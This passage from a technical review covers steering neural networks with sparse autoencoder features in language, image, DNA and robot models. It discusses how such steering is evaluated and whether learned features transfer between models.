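Multiplying can strengthen or remove a concept that is already present, but it can't introduce one. Adding takes the least computation, because the vector αd never changes and needs to be computed only once. Clamping requires running the SAE's encoder at every position to find f.

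The size of α is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's usual peak strength. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds every feature at α = 5, which is two and a half times the peak of a feature that normally peaks at 2, but an eighth of the peak of one that normally peaks at 40. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) instead multiplies a coefficient by the highest strength the feature reached in training, so a coefficient of 1 always equals that maximum.

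*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares two sources of directions, SAE features and average differences between paired examples. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, traces the average-difference method to image research. Larsen and colleagues used it in 2016 to change visible attributes in pictures from an early kind of image generator, and research on steering vectors for language models followed around 2022.

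### Text: quick to judge and easy to break

People can tell whether steering has changed a model's text just by reading it. In 2024, Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times the feature's usual maximum. The model then mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and even described itself as the bridge.

Larger tests use a second language model as the judge, so no person has to read the steered texts. For each SAE, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* sampled 300 features, kept those with a valid explanation, and steered each one on three prompts, giving at most 900 steered texts. GPT-5.1 then rated from 1 to 5 how the steered text's relation to the feature's concept differed from the unsteered text's. A rating of 3 meant no difference, and 4 or more counted as success.

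But that scale measures the concept, not the quality of the writing, which strong steering damages. Suppose steering adds a fixed amount to the score of the word "bridge" at every position, and the model chooses only between "bridge" and the best alternative. In a sentence about San Francisco, "bridge" might trail by 3, a probability of about 5%. In a recipe it might trail by 8, a probability of 0.03%. Adding 3 raises "bridge" to 50% in the first sentence and leaves it below 1% in the recipe. Adding 10 raises it to 88% even in the recipe, and the text becomes "bridge" over and over.

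A judge that scored only the concept would give the repetitive text a high score. Researchers can avoid this by also scoring fluency and taking the harmonic mean of the two scores, as F1 does with precision and recall. A text that scores 1.0 for the concept and 0.1 for fluency then gets 0.18, instead of the 0.55 an ordinary average would give.

*AxBench* found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models. Steering is easiest to test on text, but developers may need it least there, because an instruction in the prompt often works. Not all of the other kinds of model can follow instructions, and a weak steering method may be more useful where there is no easy alternative.

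### Images: a vocabulary as the measuring instrument

CLIP doesn't generate text or images, so researchers need another way to see the effect of steering. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used CLIP's caption network to turn a list of words into vectors, compared each picture with every word, and converted the similarities into probabilities. They then clamped one SAE feature to the same strength at all patches and measured how the probabilities changed.

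Joseph and colleagues' steerability score is, in effect, the squared change in each word's probability, averaged over pictures and summed over words. If a feature raises the probability of "dragon" from near 0 to near 1, the score is about 1. If it splits the probability evenly between two words, the score is ½² + ½² = 0.5, and with ten words it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which roughly means that its effect falls on fewer than ten words.

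In a late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) passed, and about 100 sent all the probability to one concept. The researchers set the steering strength to 150, beyond which nothing further changed, so the results show the effects of extreme steering and reveal little about small adjustments. Features that failed may not affect CLIP's output, may work only together with others, or may represent something the word list has no name for. A feature can also pass while favouring two unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization".

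The study also found that CLIP's own neurons were steerable about as often as SAE features, and that the best neurons had effects just as strong. But the SAE has many more features than the network has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of each, steering neurons reached about 50 of the 5,000 words in the vocabulary, while steering features reached about 550. The SAE's larger set of features therefore helps someone who wants to control a particular concept, even if the features are individually no better than neurons.

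Joseph and colleagues then used steering to fix known faults. CLIP can label a picture "tiger" because someone has written the word on it. Other classifiers rely on blond hair to guess a person's gender, or on a water background to identify a bird. The team found and suppressed features for written text, blondness and backgrounds, which improved performance on all three problems. Steering worked best overall in the middle layers, and they report the best result to date on the written-word attack. They measured classification accuracy on labelled pictures, so a test takes one run of the network per picture.

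*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers a different part of CLIP, changing only the summary position in the last layer, where CLIP discards the patches anyway. On a larger version of CLIP, with a separate SAE for each dataset, this raised accuracy on all three datasets tested. A smaller version gained more, which the paper attributes to the larger model's stronger starting point.

In Goodfire's Paint with Ember, a research preview from 2025, the user picks a feature and paints it onto part of a canvas, and an image generator draws the matching content there. This works because the generator's layers keep a grid of positions that roughly follows the layout of the picture, so strengthening a lion feature at the top-left positions tends to produce a lion in the top left. The user can judge the picture in seconds, but a success rate is harder to measure because users who get a poor result will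 just try again.

### DNA: nobody can look at the result

Steering would be especially valuable for Evo 2 because researchers can't ask it in words for a protein of a particular shape. They can prompt it with the beginning of a gene, but that gives them much less precise control than a written request would. Goodfire reports only "early signs of life" in steering Evo 2 to engineer new protein structures, and says this is considerably more complex than steering a language model. On its page for the same project, the Arc Institute makes the stronger claim that the SAE can control features to generate specific DNA sequences. Neither gives a success rate, so Goodfire's more cautious description is safer to rely on.

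The formulas carry over easily, but their effect is hard to check in DNA. Suppose a researcher clamps the feature for alpha helices, a common coiled shape in proteins, while Evo 2 writes 900 letters of DNA. The output is a string such as ATGGCT…, and nobody can tell by reading it whether the protein would contain more helices. Running the SAE on the new sequence doesn't help much either, because an active helix feature may show only that the steered model wrote DNA that the same model associates with the feature.

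A simple first check, a little like a fluency score, is whether stop codons interrupt the gene. A cell reads coding DNA three letters at a time, and 3 of the 64 possible triplets are stop codons. If steering had reduced the output to random letters, the chance of 300 triplets without a stop would be (61/64)³⁰⁰, less than one in a million. An uninterrupted gene therefore shows that steering hasn't destroyed the most basic structure, but it gives no information about helices.

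To measure steering's effect on helices, the researcher can translate the DNA into a protein, predict its structure with a model such as AlphaFold 3, and compare its share of helix with that of proteins from unsteered runs. Goodfire used AlphaFold 3 similarly, overlaying Evo 2's helix and sheet features on the predicted structure of a natural *E. coli* protein. This supports the features' names, but a natural sequence has already been through natural selection, while a steered one may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data. In that case, both models could be wrong together.

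The Evo 2 team has also controlled generation without changing the model's activations. In the Evo 2 preprint, the model generates many continuations, and two other networks, Enformer and Borzoi, predict how accessible each one would be to the cell's machinery. The search keeps the continuations with the best predictions. Testing steering also relies on outside predictors, so steering Evo 2 wouldn't remove the need for them.

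To settle the question, researchers have to order the DNA, put it into cells and measure what the cells make, which takes days or weeks. A language-model team can test 900 steered texts and discover that its α was too high before a biologist receives the first sequence. In practice, a DNA team would use the predictor to choose a few candidates for the laboratory, so the predictor's errors would affect which sequences get tested.

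### Robots: closed-loop tests and how many rollouts they need

Engineers can test a robot policy open-loop, by feeding it recorded camera images and comparing its predicted movements with a person's. In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out each movement, which changes the next image it receives. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose steering shifts every movement half a millimetre to the left. An open-loop test would show a harmless-looking error of half a millimetre per movement. In a closed-loop test, twenty movements would put the hand a centimetre off if the robot didn't correct the error. In one experiment on a real arm, Grant and colleagues found that moving the object by about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

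A closed-loop test usually ends in a plain success or failure, which carries little information, so comparisons need many rollouts. For two conditions with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 50% from 60% requires n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384.2, which rounds up to 385 rollouts per condition, or 770 in total. Telling 50% from 80% takes 36 rollouts per condition, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

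A comparison that needs 770 rollouts is practical in simulation. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to train their SAEs and run more than 420,000 rollouts. A rollout therefore took at most about a minute and a half on average, and 770 would take about 18 hours on one processor. On a real arm, at two minutes per attempt including putting the objects back, 770 rollouts would take a person about 26 hours. Häon and colleagues, who steered a real arm with "slow" and "low" neurons, ran ten rollouts per condition, which is enough to detect only very large effects.

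The formula also assumes that rollouts are independent, and they often aren't. In one long task, Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 failed all 25 rollouts from one block of consecutive seeds (the numbers that set the starting conditions), but succeeded 23 and 20 times on neighbouring blocks of 25. Testing normal behaviour on one block and steering on the next could therefore show a difference of 92 percentage points even if steering had no effect. Using the same starting conditions for both avoids this, but a claim about the task in general still needs many different layouts.

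### Which features engineers can observe and control

Buurmeijer and colleagues borrow two ideas from control engineering, observability and controllability, to define what steering a robot requires. They call any measurable property of the robot's behaviour a feature. A feature is observable at a layer if one fixed formula recovers its value from the activations for every input. It is controllable to a target range if one fixed way of changing the activations brings the behaviour into that range for every input. No real feature meets these definitions exactly, so they report how accurately the formula recovers the feature's value and how often the behaviour reaches the target range.

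Timing matters for both reading and changing a robot's choice. At the start of a rollout, it may not be possible to tell from the activations whether the robot will take a mug by the rim or the handle. Once the gripper has closed on the handle, changing the activations can't undo that choice.

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on recordings from three robot datasets. States, such as the position of the hand, were generally easier to read than actions, such as the next movement, and π0.5 had the highest average accuracy on two of the datasets. They had drawn a stronger contrast between π0.5 and OpenVLA in a workshop abstract, but in the current version they find readable information in both kinds of architecture, with accuracy that varies by model, dataset and feature.

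Their controller makes the smallest change that brings the reading into range. The observer is a probe, ξ̂ = w · x + b, where x is the average activation over positions. If the reading is above the upper limit, the controller adds

u = (upper limit − ξ̂) × w / ‖w‖²

to every position. It does the same with the lower limit if the reading is too low, and nothing if the reading is already in range. For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and x = (1, 3), so the reading is 3. If the engineer wants a value between 1 and 2, then u = (2 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, −0.8). The activation becomes (0.4, 2.2), and the reading is exactly 2.

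Unlike ordinary steering, this controller leaves the robot alone as long as it behaves as required. In closed-loop tests with π0.5, in the LIBERO simulator and on a real arm, the behaviour stayed within the limits more often, the robot kept its task performance, and computing time rose by only about 1%. Grant and colleagues report that the controller changed the real arm's grasp and choice of object. A probe reading within range doesn't guarantee the required behaviour, because the network may not use the information the probe reads, and only closed-loop tests can rule that out.

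### Why an intervention works on one robot model and not another

Grant and colleagues first reported results in a workshop abstract covering more than 25,000 rollouts on three robot models: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and the language-free ACT. One of their clearest findings was that the effect of replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions depended on how the model outputs movements. OpenVLA, which uses 256 movement bins, never succeeded with the reconstructions except at the last layer. OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same Llama 2 core but outputs continuous numbers, succeeded 99.2% of the time.

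Grant and colleagues attribute the failure to the bins, as Jin and colleagues did for a similar one. If bin 130 scores 5.0 and bin 170 scores 4.9, an error of 0.2 can switch the choice, and the model then bases the rest of the seven numbers on the wrong bin. The same error would shift a continuous output only slightly.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenVLA-OFT differs in other ways. For example, it produces eight steps of movement in a single pass, so an error in one number can't feed into the next. The 99.2% is also a favourable figure. With activations passed through the SAE, success averaged 80.1% across all 32 layers and four groups of tasks, compared with 95.4% normally. OpenVLA failed when its activations were replaced, which Jin and colleagues avoided by adding only the change in a feature.

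Averaging over positions turned out to be another hazard. Many language-model tools summarise a passage by averaging its activations, and the equivalent for a robot is to average over the upcoming steps of movement. The current version of the study trained SAEs on separate positions and on averages, and ran the robots on the reconstructions:

| Model | Normal success | SAE on separate positions | SAE on averaged positions |
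|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5, the 50 positions distinguish approaching an object from grasping it and from finishing, and averaging them erases those differences. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, was at most 5%, so it did not reveal the problem. X-VLA did better with averages, however, and SmolVLA hardly changed, so a setting chosen by testing on π0.5 would be wrong for X-VLA.

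The way the team wrote the result back also mattered. In single matched tests with averaged SAEs, adding only the SAE's edit to the original activation raised success from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. This result helps explain why Buurmeijer and colleagues could read an average and still steer well. If two positions hold 2 and 4, replacing both with the average gives 3 and 3, whereas subtracting 1 from both gives 1 and 3, which keeps the difference between them. The team didn't try this method on π0.5.

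The same steering strength can also affect models very differently. Multiplying features in π0.5's action expert by −3 cut its success rate by 84 percentage points, while the same factor cut OpenVLA-OFT's by only 6.

### Instructions that the model encodes but does not act on

Grant and colleagues claimed in the workshop version that vision completely dominates language. The models encoded the type of prompt, as the probes had shown, but robots succeeded about as often with an empty prompt as with the right one (p > 0.24). The larger study doesn't support the finding that an empty prompt works about as well. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks with different objects, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where ten goals share one scene. A drop that large would usually show up in about ten rollouts per condition, so the two versions probably tested different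 tasks or settings.

The revised conclusion is that the instruction matters when the scene doesn't reveal the task. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time on the object tasks but 12% on the shared-scene tasks. SmolVLA, trained on LIBERO, failed all 500 object rollouts without an instruction, so the effect also depends on the model. The 500-rollout figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA are less precise than they look because each of the ten tasks in a group started from a single fixed layout.

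Even when π0.5 needs an instruction to start, the object's name seems to have little influence on where the robot's hand goes. Grant and colleagues changed the name but kept the scene the same, and found no significant change in the hand's final position in any of three groups of tasks, although one of the tests was small.

The team replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then tried to restore the instruction's effect by adding one direction at an early layer of PaliGemma, π0.5's vision-language network. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with filler alone and 6 with a random direction of the same size. They had tried later layers first, without success.

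The same method didn't work on every model. On SmolVLA, a single direction failed at every strength tested, and a separate change was needed at each position of the instruction. Even these separate changes didn't work on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language network. The edits also came from rollouts with the real instruction in the same scene, so they restored a goal the robot could already reach.

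### Replaying one task's activations in another

Grant and colleagues recorded activations from two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then substituted them at every step while the robot worked in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the robot's movements followed the recorded task more closely than the current one, and it completed the current task only 2.6% of the time. If the activations had held an idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene. Random directions of the same size pushed the movements towards the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about chance.

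The effect varied between models. The robot followed the recorded task in 52.1% of rollouts on SmolVLA and 57.0% on GR00T N1.5. The figure for X-VLA was 99.8%, but this excludes steps where the movements resembled both tasks about equally. It falls to 52.8% when those steps are included and movement is measured differently.

The researchers also blended recorded and live activations in π0.5. With 25% recorded activations, 4 of 35 rollouts followed the recorded task, and with 50%, 34 did. At 25%, the robot completed its own task in only 19 of 35 rollouts, compared with 34 without blending. The smaller blend therefore damaged the robot's normal skill while giving the researchers little control, much as strong steering degrades generated text.

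The team then repeated the replay on a real UR10e arm, whose policy succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. When the instruction was to put a toy in a bowl, replaying the block-stacking task made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials. The reverse replay worked in 18 of 26 trials and failed when the gripper couldn't hold the soft toy. Without replay the arm never switched tasks, and random directions made it switch once in 48 trials. A few dozen rollouts are enough to detect differences this large.

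For π0.5, the replay also had to copy the random numbers that the model refines into movements. If the researcher overwrites the expert's activations but keeps new random numbers, the refinement can't remove them properly, and the leftover distorts the movement. The team therefore reused the original random numbers on the real arm, but not in the simulations, where the measure compares only the direction of movement and hides much of the distortion.

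Finally, they moved the recorded object 10 to 15 centimetres before replaying the activations. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on nothing or picked up whatever block was there. When given the matching instruction without replay, the same policy reached for the object in its new place.

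## Whether features found in language models carry over to other networks

Grant and colleagues moved activations from one task to another, but always within the same robot model. Moving features between models could save far more work, because building and labelling a dictionary of features takes a lot of computing. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) put the computing used for Gemma Scope, the public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's Gemma text models, at about 20% of that used for GPT-3. They estimate that relabelling the features of Gemma 2 2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model.

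People who say that features "transfer" can mean four quite different things. The table lists them from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| Form of transfer | What researchers keep | What they have to learn again |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reuse | The whole dictionary, with its labels | Nothing |
| Translation | The dictionary, a probe or a steering direction | A map from one model's activations to the other's |
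| Joint dictionary | The numbering, so that feature 12 should mean the same in every model | The dictionary, from all the models at once |
| Recipe reuse | The method and the code | Everything else |

Reusing an SAE unchanged on another model can fail even when both models have exactly the same concepts. If model A stores "dog" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and model B stores it along (0.8, −0.6), an SAE trained on A takes the dot product of B's "dog" activation with (0.6, 0.8) and gets 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so its dog feature stays inactive on every dog. Rotating B's vectors by 90 degrees fixes this. Nothing ties a transformer's concepts to particular directions in its residual stream, so there is no reason to expect two models that started from different random weights to use the same ones. Unchanged reuse is therefore plausible mainly when one model was derived from the other or the two were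 trained to match.

### Two text models from the same family

The easiest case is a pair of text models that learned from the same data and split text into the same tokens. Every activation in one model then has a counterpart in the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a small and a larger model from each of three families and learned two translations for each pair:

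Up: h(large) ≈ P · h(small) + p

Down: h(small) ≈ Q · h(large) + q

P and Q are matrices, and p and q are constant vectors. Training minimizes the squared error of both translations, plus a penalty when translating up and back down doesn't return the original vector. The team tested the translations by running the early layers of one model, translating the activations, and using the later layers of the other model to predict the next word. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

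| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For GPT-2, starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one worked about as well as using the small model alone. The other two pairs lost more performance. In the Gemma pair, going from the small model to the large one gave a higher loss than either model alone. A loss of 2.36 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9.4% for the correct word, and a loss of 3.28 to about 3.8%.

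With both translations, a researcher can turn an SAE for the small model into one for the large model by translating the large model's activation down, running the SAE, and translating the reconstruction back up. Because the translations are linear apart from the constants, these three steps combine into a single SAE whose feature directions are P times the original ones.

The translated SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained directly on the large model. For the Gemma pair, Chen and colleagues report that 21% to 42% of the variance was left unexplained. This is partly because Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per position and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so features from the small model can cover at most 2,304 of the large model's independent directions. They cannot capture anything the 9B model stores only in the remaining 1,280.

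A translated SAE is still a useful starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computing than an SAE trained from random weights, including the computing used to learn the translation. That estimate assumes that the activations are already on disk. For small dictionaries, the translation can take more computing than it saves.

Chen and colleagues separated structural features from content features by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. A feature for the last comma in a list stays active when a sentence about fruit becomes a sentence about pets, but a feature for food doesn't. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while content features varied more, with many transferring well and many badly.

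Steering directions also transferred unevenly. The team took a direction that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language, translated it to the other Gemma model, and tried it on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and better for more common ones. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. An engineer who translates a direction therefore has to test it in the new model, even in this favourable case.

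Chen and colleagues didn't test models from different families. Llama and Gemma split words differently, so a word that fills one position in Llama may fill two in Gemma, and researchers have to decide which activations correspond before they can learn a translation between the two models.

### Models with a language model inside

Chat models that accept images, and most vision-language-action models (VLAs), contain a language model. LLaVA, OpenVLA and π0.5 all pass image patches through one. The patches enter a residual stream that already had text features before any training on images, which is a good reason to try a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text on them.

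Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether SAEs trained only on Gemma's text activations could be reused unchanged on PaliGemma 2, a Google model that adds image input to Gemma 2. They trained simple classifiers on the SAE features to sort photographs of everyday things, flowers and Indian dishes. They describe the results as promising but preliminary.

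Accurate classification is weak evidence that the features kept their meaning. The classifier learns which features to use from labelled pictures, so a "cooking recipes" feature that happened to respond to dolphins would be as useful for recognising dolphins as a real dolphin feature.

A second test by Gallifant and colleagues checked more directly whether features keep their meaning when a model processes images. They showed 100 pictures from each of 100 categories to a LLaVA-style model built on the first version of Gemma 2B, then looked up the existing text labels of the features that responded. The labels were more relevant in deeper layers. At layer 0, the top feature for dolphins was labeled as being about cooking recipes and server deployment, and it was active on 30 of the 100 dolphin pictures. At layer 10, a feature labeled as being about underwater animals and marine research was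 active on 88.

For pictures of clouds, the top two features at layer 12 were "divine creation and celestial glory", active on 92 of 100 pictures, and cloud computing, active on 89. The pictures' activations may land near the word "cloud", and the cloud computing feature may respond partly to that word. A person who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had detected cloud computing in the pictures. The counts also don't measure how selective the features are. The team discarded only features that were active on more than 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures, so a feature active on 89 cloud pictures could also be active on 900 others.

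Kravets and colleagues kept the text SAE unchanged and adapted the image side to fit it. In a LLaVA-style model, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's vectors into the language model's format. It is a learned translation, and its usual training only rewards good answers about pictures. The team added a second term:

loss = answer loss + ‖SAE(x) − x‖²

Here x is the activation at an image patch. The second term is an average over patches and a chosen set of layers, and it is small when the text SAE can rebuild these activations from text features. The image encoder and the language model stayed fixed throughout.

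Without the extra term, image patches in the Gemma models began to resemble text only in the last layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B they never did. With it, the patches matched the text SAEs from the first layer onward in every model tested. To check the labels, the team took the three strongest features at each layer and used a language model to judge whether at least one label described something in the picture. For Gemma 2 2B with the image encoder DINOv2, the extra term roughly tripled this matching rate on average. The criterion is lenient, since a picture of a kitchen passes if one feature is for food and the other two are unrelated.

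To test whether features also respond at the right place in the picture, Kravets and colleagues checked if the patch that most strongly activated a matched feature lay inside the box around the corresponding object. It did 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, 70.2% with the I-JEPA encoder, and 20.1% with CLIP. They attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole picture over local detail.

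The steering tests give better evidence than the labels. In 100 photographs, Kravets and colleagues chose the patches covering one object and either subtracted its text direction or added the direction for a different object. A language model then scored the new description from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the change succeeded and the description included nothing else that was invented.

| Method | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
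|---|---|---|
| Text SAE, DINOv2, with the extra term | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same, without the extra term | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text SAE, CLIP, with the extra term | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Best SAE trained on CLIP itself | 1.06 | 0.99 |

The extra term accounted for most of the difference, but only with an encoder that keeps track of location. With CLIP, the features taken from text did worse than features trained on CLIP. Even in the best setting, removing a feature caused 49 of the 100 descriptions to gain details that weren't in the photograph. When the team subtracted the "cat" feature from the model's representation of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

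The study shows that training can make image activations fit a text dictionary, but not that the image encoder already had the same features. The results without the extra term suggest that the usual projector doesn't produce them reliably. Kravets and colleagues also note that a rare visual concept with no feature of its own may activate a broader one. Benchmark scores generally fell slightly for the small Gemma model and mostly rose for Llama-3.1-8B.

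Another option is to train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on both text and images inside the same model. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a chat model that accepts images. With an ordinary SAE at layer 15, the inputs that activated the same feature were more alike for text than for images, with scores of 0.869 for text and 0.492 for images on a similarity measure introduced by Pach and colleagues. One image feature for a park bench also responded to the grass around it.

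To fix this, they grouped neighbouring patches that attend to one another, and added penalties that push each feature to cover one group and stay out of the others. At layer 15, the overlap between features and groups rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some of this increase was expected, because the measure compares features with the same kind of group that the training rewarded. A better test uses a language model to check whether a feature's images and texts describe the same concept. On that test, Liao and colleagues report an average gain of about 3%, and 4.3% at layer 5. The improvement on the text side is interesting because the penalties applied only to images, but the gain is small.

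None of these studies tried the easiest experiment on robot models, which is to run existing text SAEs on π0.5's vision-language network, PaliGemma. PaliGemma is based on Gemma 2B and has 2,048 numbers per position, which matches the input size of the text SAEs that Gallifant and colleagues used, so those SAEs would run on it directly. Their features may still be meaningful there, since readable word directions survived robot training in π0. But fine-tuning regrouped π0.5's activations by scene instead of by object, so an old "bowl" feature could now respond to one particular kitchen. The SAEs wouldn't fit the action expert, which has only 1,024 numbers per position.

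So far, the evidence on robot models is mostly about reusing the method for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Grant and colleagues trained new SAEs for each of their policies, and they caution that each finding is "specific to each model tested". The best settings for one policy sometimes made another fail, so the method also needed changes.

### The modality gap in CLIP

CLIP is a less obvious case, because its pictures don't pass through a language model and only share an output space with captions. Pictures and captions occupy separate regions of that space, a separation called the modality gap, so a photograph of a baseball game and the sentence "a baseball game" do not end up close together.

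The gap between picture and caption embeddings doesn't stop CLIP from matching them, because matching only requires the right caption to be closer than the wrong ones. It does matter when someone treats the two kinds of embedding as interchangeable. For example, suppose all captions have a value near 1 in some coordinate and all pictures have a value near −1. A probe trained on captions to detect sport might give that coordinate some weight, since it is nearly constant in the training data and the probe's constant term can cancel its effect. On pictures the cancellation fails, and the probe's score shifts by about the same amount for every picture.

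Subtracting the average picture vector and the average caption vector would remove a constant shift between the two sets. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch that such a shift can't explain. They trained one SAE on picture vectors and another on caption vectors, then looked for features that were active on the same picture–caption pairs. In CLIP, a baseball feature for pictures and a baseball feature for captions had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.58). For "policeman", the angle was 60 degrees. More strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer in direction, but even the strongest generally didn't point the same way in any of the four models tested.

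Some of that distance may come from the SAEs, since two SAEs trained on identical data also differ in the features they learn. The modality gap in its simplest form, a constant shift between modalities, isn't enough to explain the distance, because the SAEs' bias terms can absorb such a shift.

This mismatch can lead a joint dictionary to learn separate features for the same concept in pictures and captions. For example, if the direction for baseball is (1, 0) in pictures and (0.6, 0.8) in captions, an SAE with one feature for both would do best with the direction halfway between them, (0.894, 0.447). It would reconstruct the picture vector as (0.8, 0.4), leaving a squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. With two features the error is zero, so training favours two whenever the dictionary has room. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding a penalty that pushes both onto one feature, but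 Lee and colleagues prove, for a simplified SAE, that a penalty strong enough to work always reduces reconstruction accuracy.

One proposal is to keep the two dictionaries separate and pair up their features afterwards. A standard matching algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation, and the caption features are then renumbered to match, without changing any of the directions.

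The team compared the methods by using only the SAE features to find the right caption for each picture in a standard set of photographs. A single shared SAE ranked a correct caption first for 6.1% of pictures, the best version with a penalty for 7.1%, and the paired SAEs for 16.0%. Before pairing, the separate SAEs scored 0.0%, as expected, because the same feature number means different things in the two dictionaries. The penalty did slightly better than the pairing at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, with 26.6% against 25.1%. All the methods had low success rates, so the pairing is far from a complete mapping between pictures and words.

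Lee and colleagues needed a large collection of captioned pictures to find out which features respond together. Researchers working on other models may lack a comparable collection.

### One dictionary for several image models

Different image models can process the same picture, so their inputs are easy to match. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary on three such models: DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone; SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures; and a vision transformer trained to classify pictures. Two of the researchers list Goodfire among their affiliations.

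Each model has its own encoder and its own set of feature directions, but all three share one list of 6,144 features. At every training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and tries to rebuild the activations of all three from the result:

loss = error on DINOv2 + error on SigLIP + error on the classifier

This loss stays low only if feature 12 helps rebuild all three models, whichever one it came from. Training took about three days on one graphics processor.

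Each model's features reconstructed its own activations best, but they also explained some of the variance in the other models' activations. The team measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the models, on a scale where 1 means equally active in all three and 0 means active in only one. Over 1,000 features had the maximum score. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the score of ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 for a feature that is active equally often in two models and never in the third.

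A feature can be spread evenly across the models without representing the same concept in each. A feature active on 100 patches of dogs in one model, 100 patches of cars in another and 100 patches of sky in the third would also score 1. The team therefore counted how often a feature was active in all three models at the same patch. For roughly the first 100 features, this happened 50–80% of the time. Over a larger set, it happened for 27% of activations in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the classifier. The features that mattered most for reconstruction were usually the most widely shared.

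Between 23% and 38% of the joint dictionary's directions had a close match in an SAE trained on one model alone, compared with none for random directions. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that the rest are shared concepts that separate training misses. Another possibility is that the joint loss favors compromise directions that suit all three models but are not features of any of them. SAEs trained on the same model also vary between runs, so some mismatch is expected anyway.

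Some features were active only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. A few were specific to SigLIP, and some of these responded both to a thing and to written text about it. These differences fit the models' training, since DINOv2's rewards recognising a scene from different crops and angles, while SigLIP's rewards anything that helps match an image to its caption.

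### Do networks converge on the same representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that large models are converging on one shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that pictures and sentences record the same world, so a model that predicts either well enough will need to represent the same objects and relations. If the hypothesis is right, features should transfer more easily as models improve, and interpretability tools built for text models should gradually come to work on other kinds of models.

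*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* provides the widest evidence for common structure. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) studied 36 vision, audio and language models, including versions of CLIP and Llama-3.1-8B. For each class, such as a kind of animal in photographs or a word in children's stories, they averaged the activations of all its examples. They then assigned each example to the class whose average was closest in direction to the example's own activations.

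The differences between examples and their class average leaned towards a few rival classes. Pictures of leopards vary towards snow leopards and jaguars, and activations that predict the word "forest" vary towards "park" and "garden". In CLIP, the strongest competitor for 90% of a class's examples was one of about 14 rivals, compared with about 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

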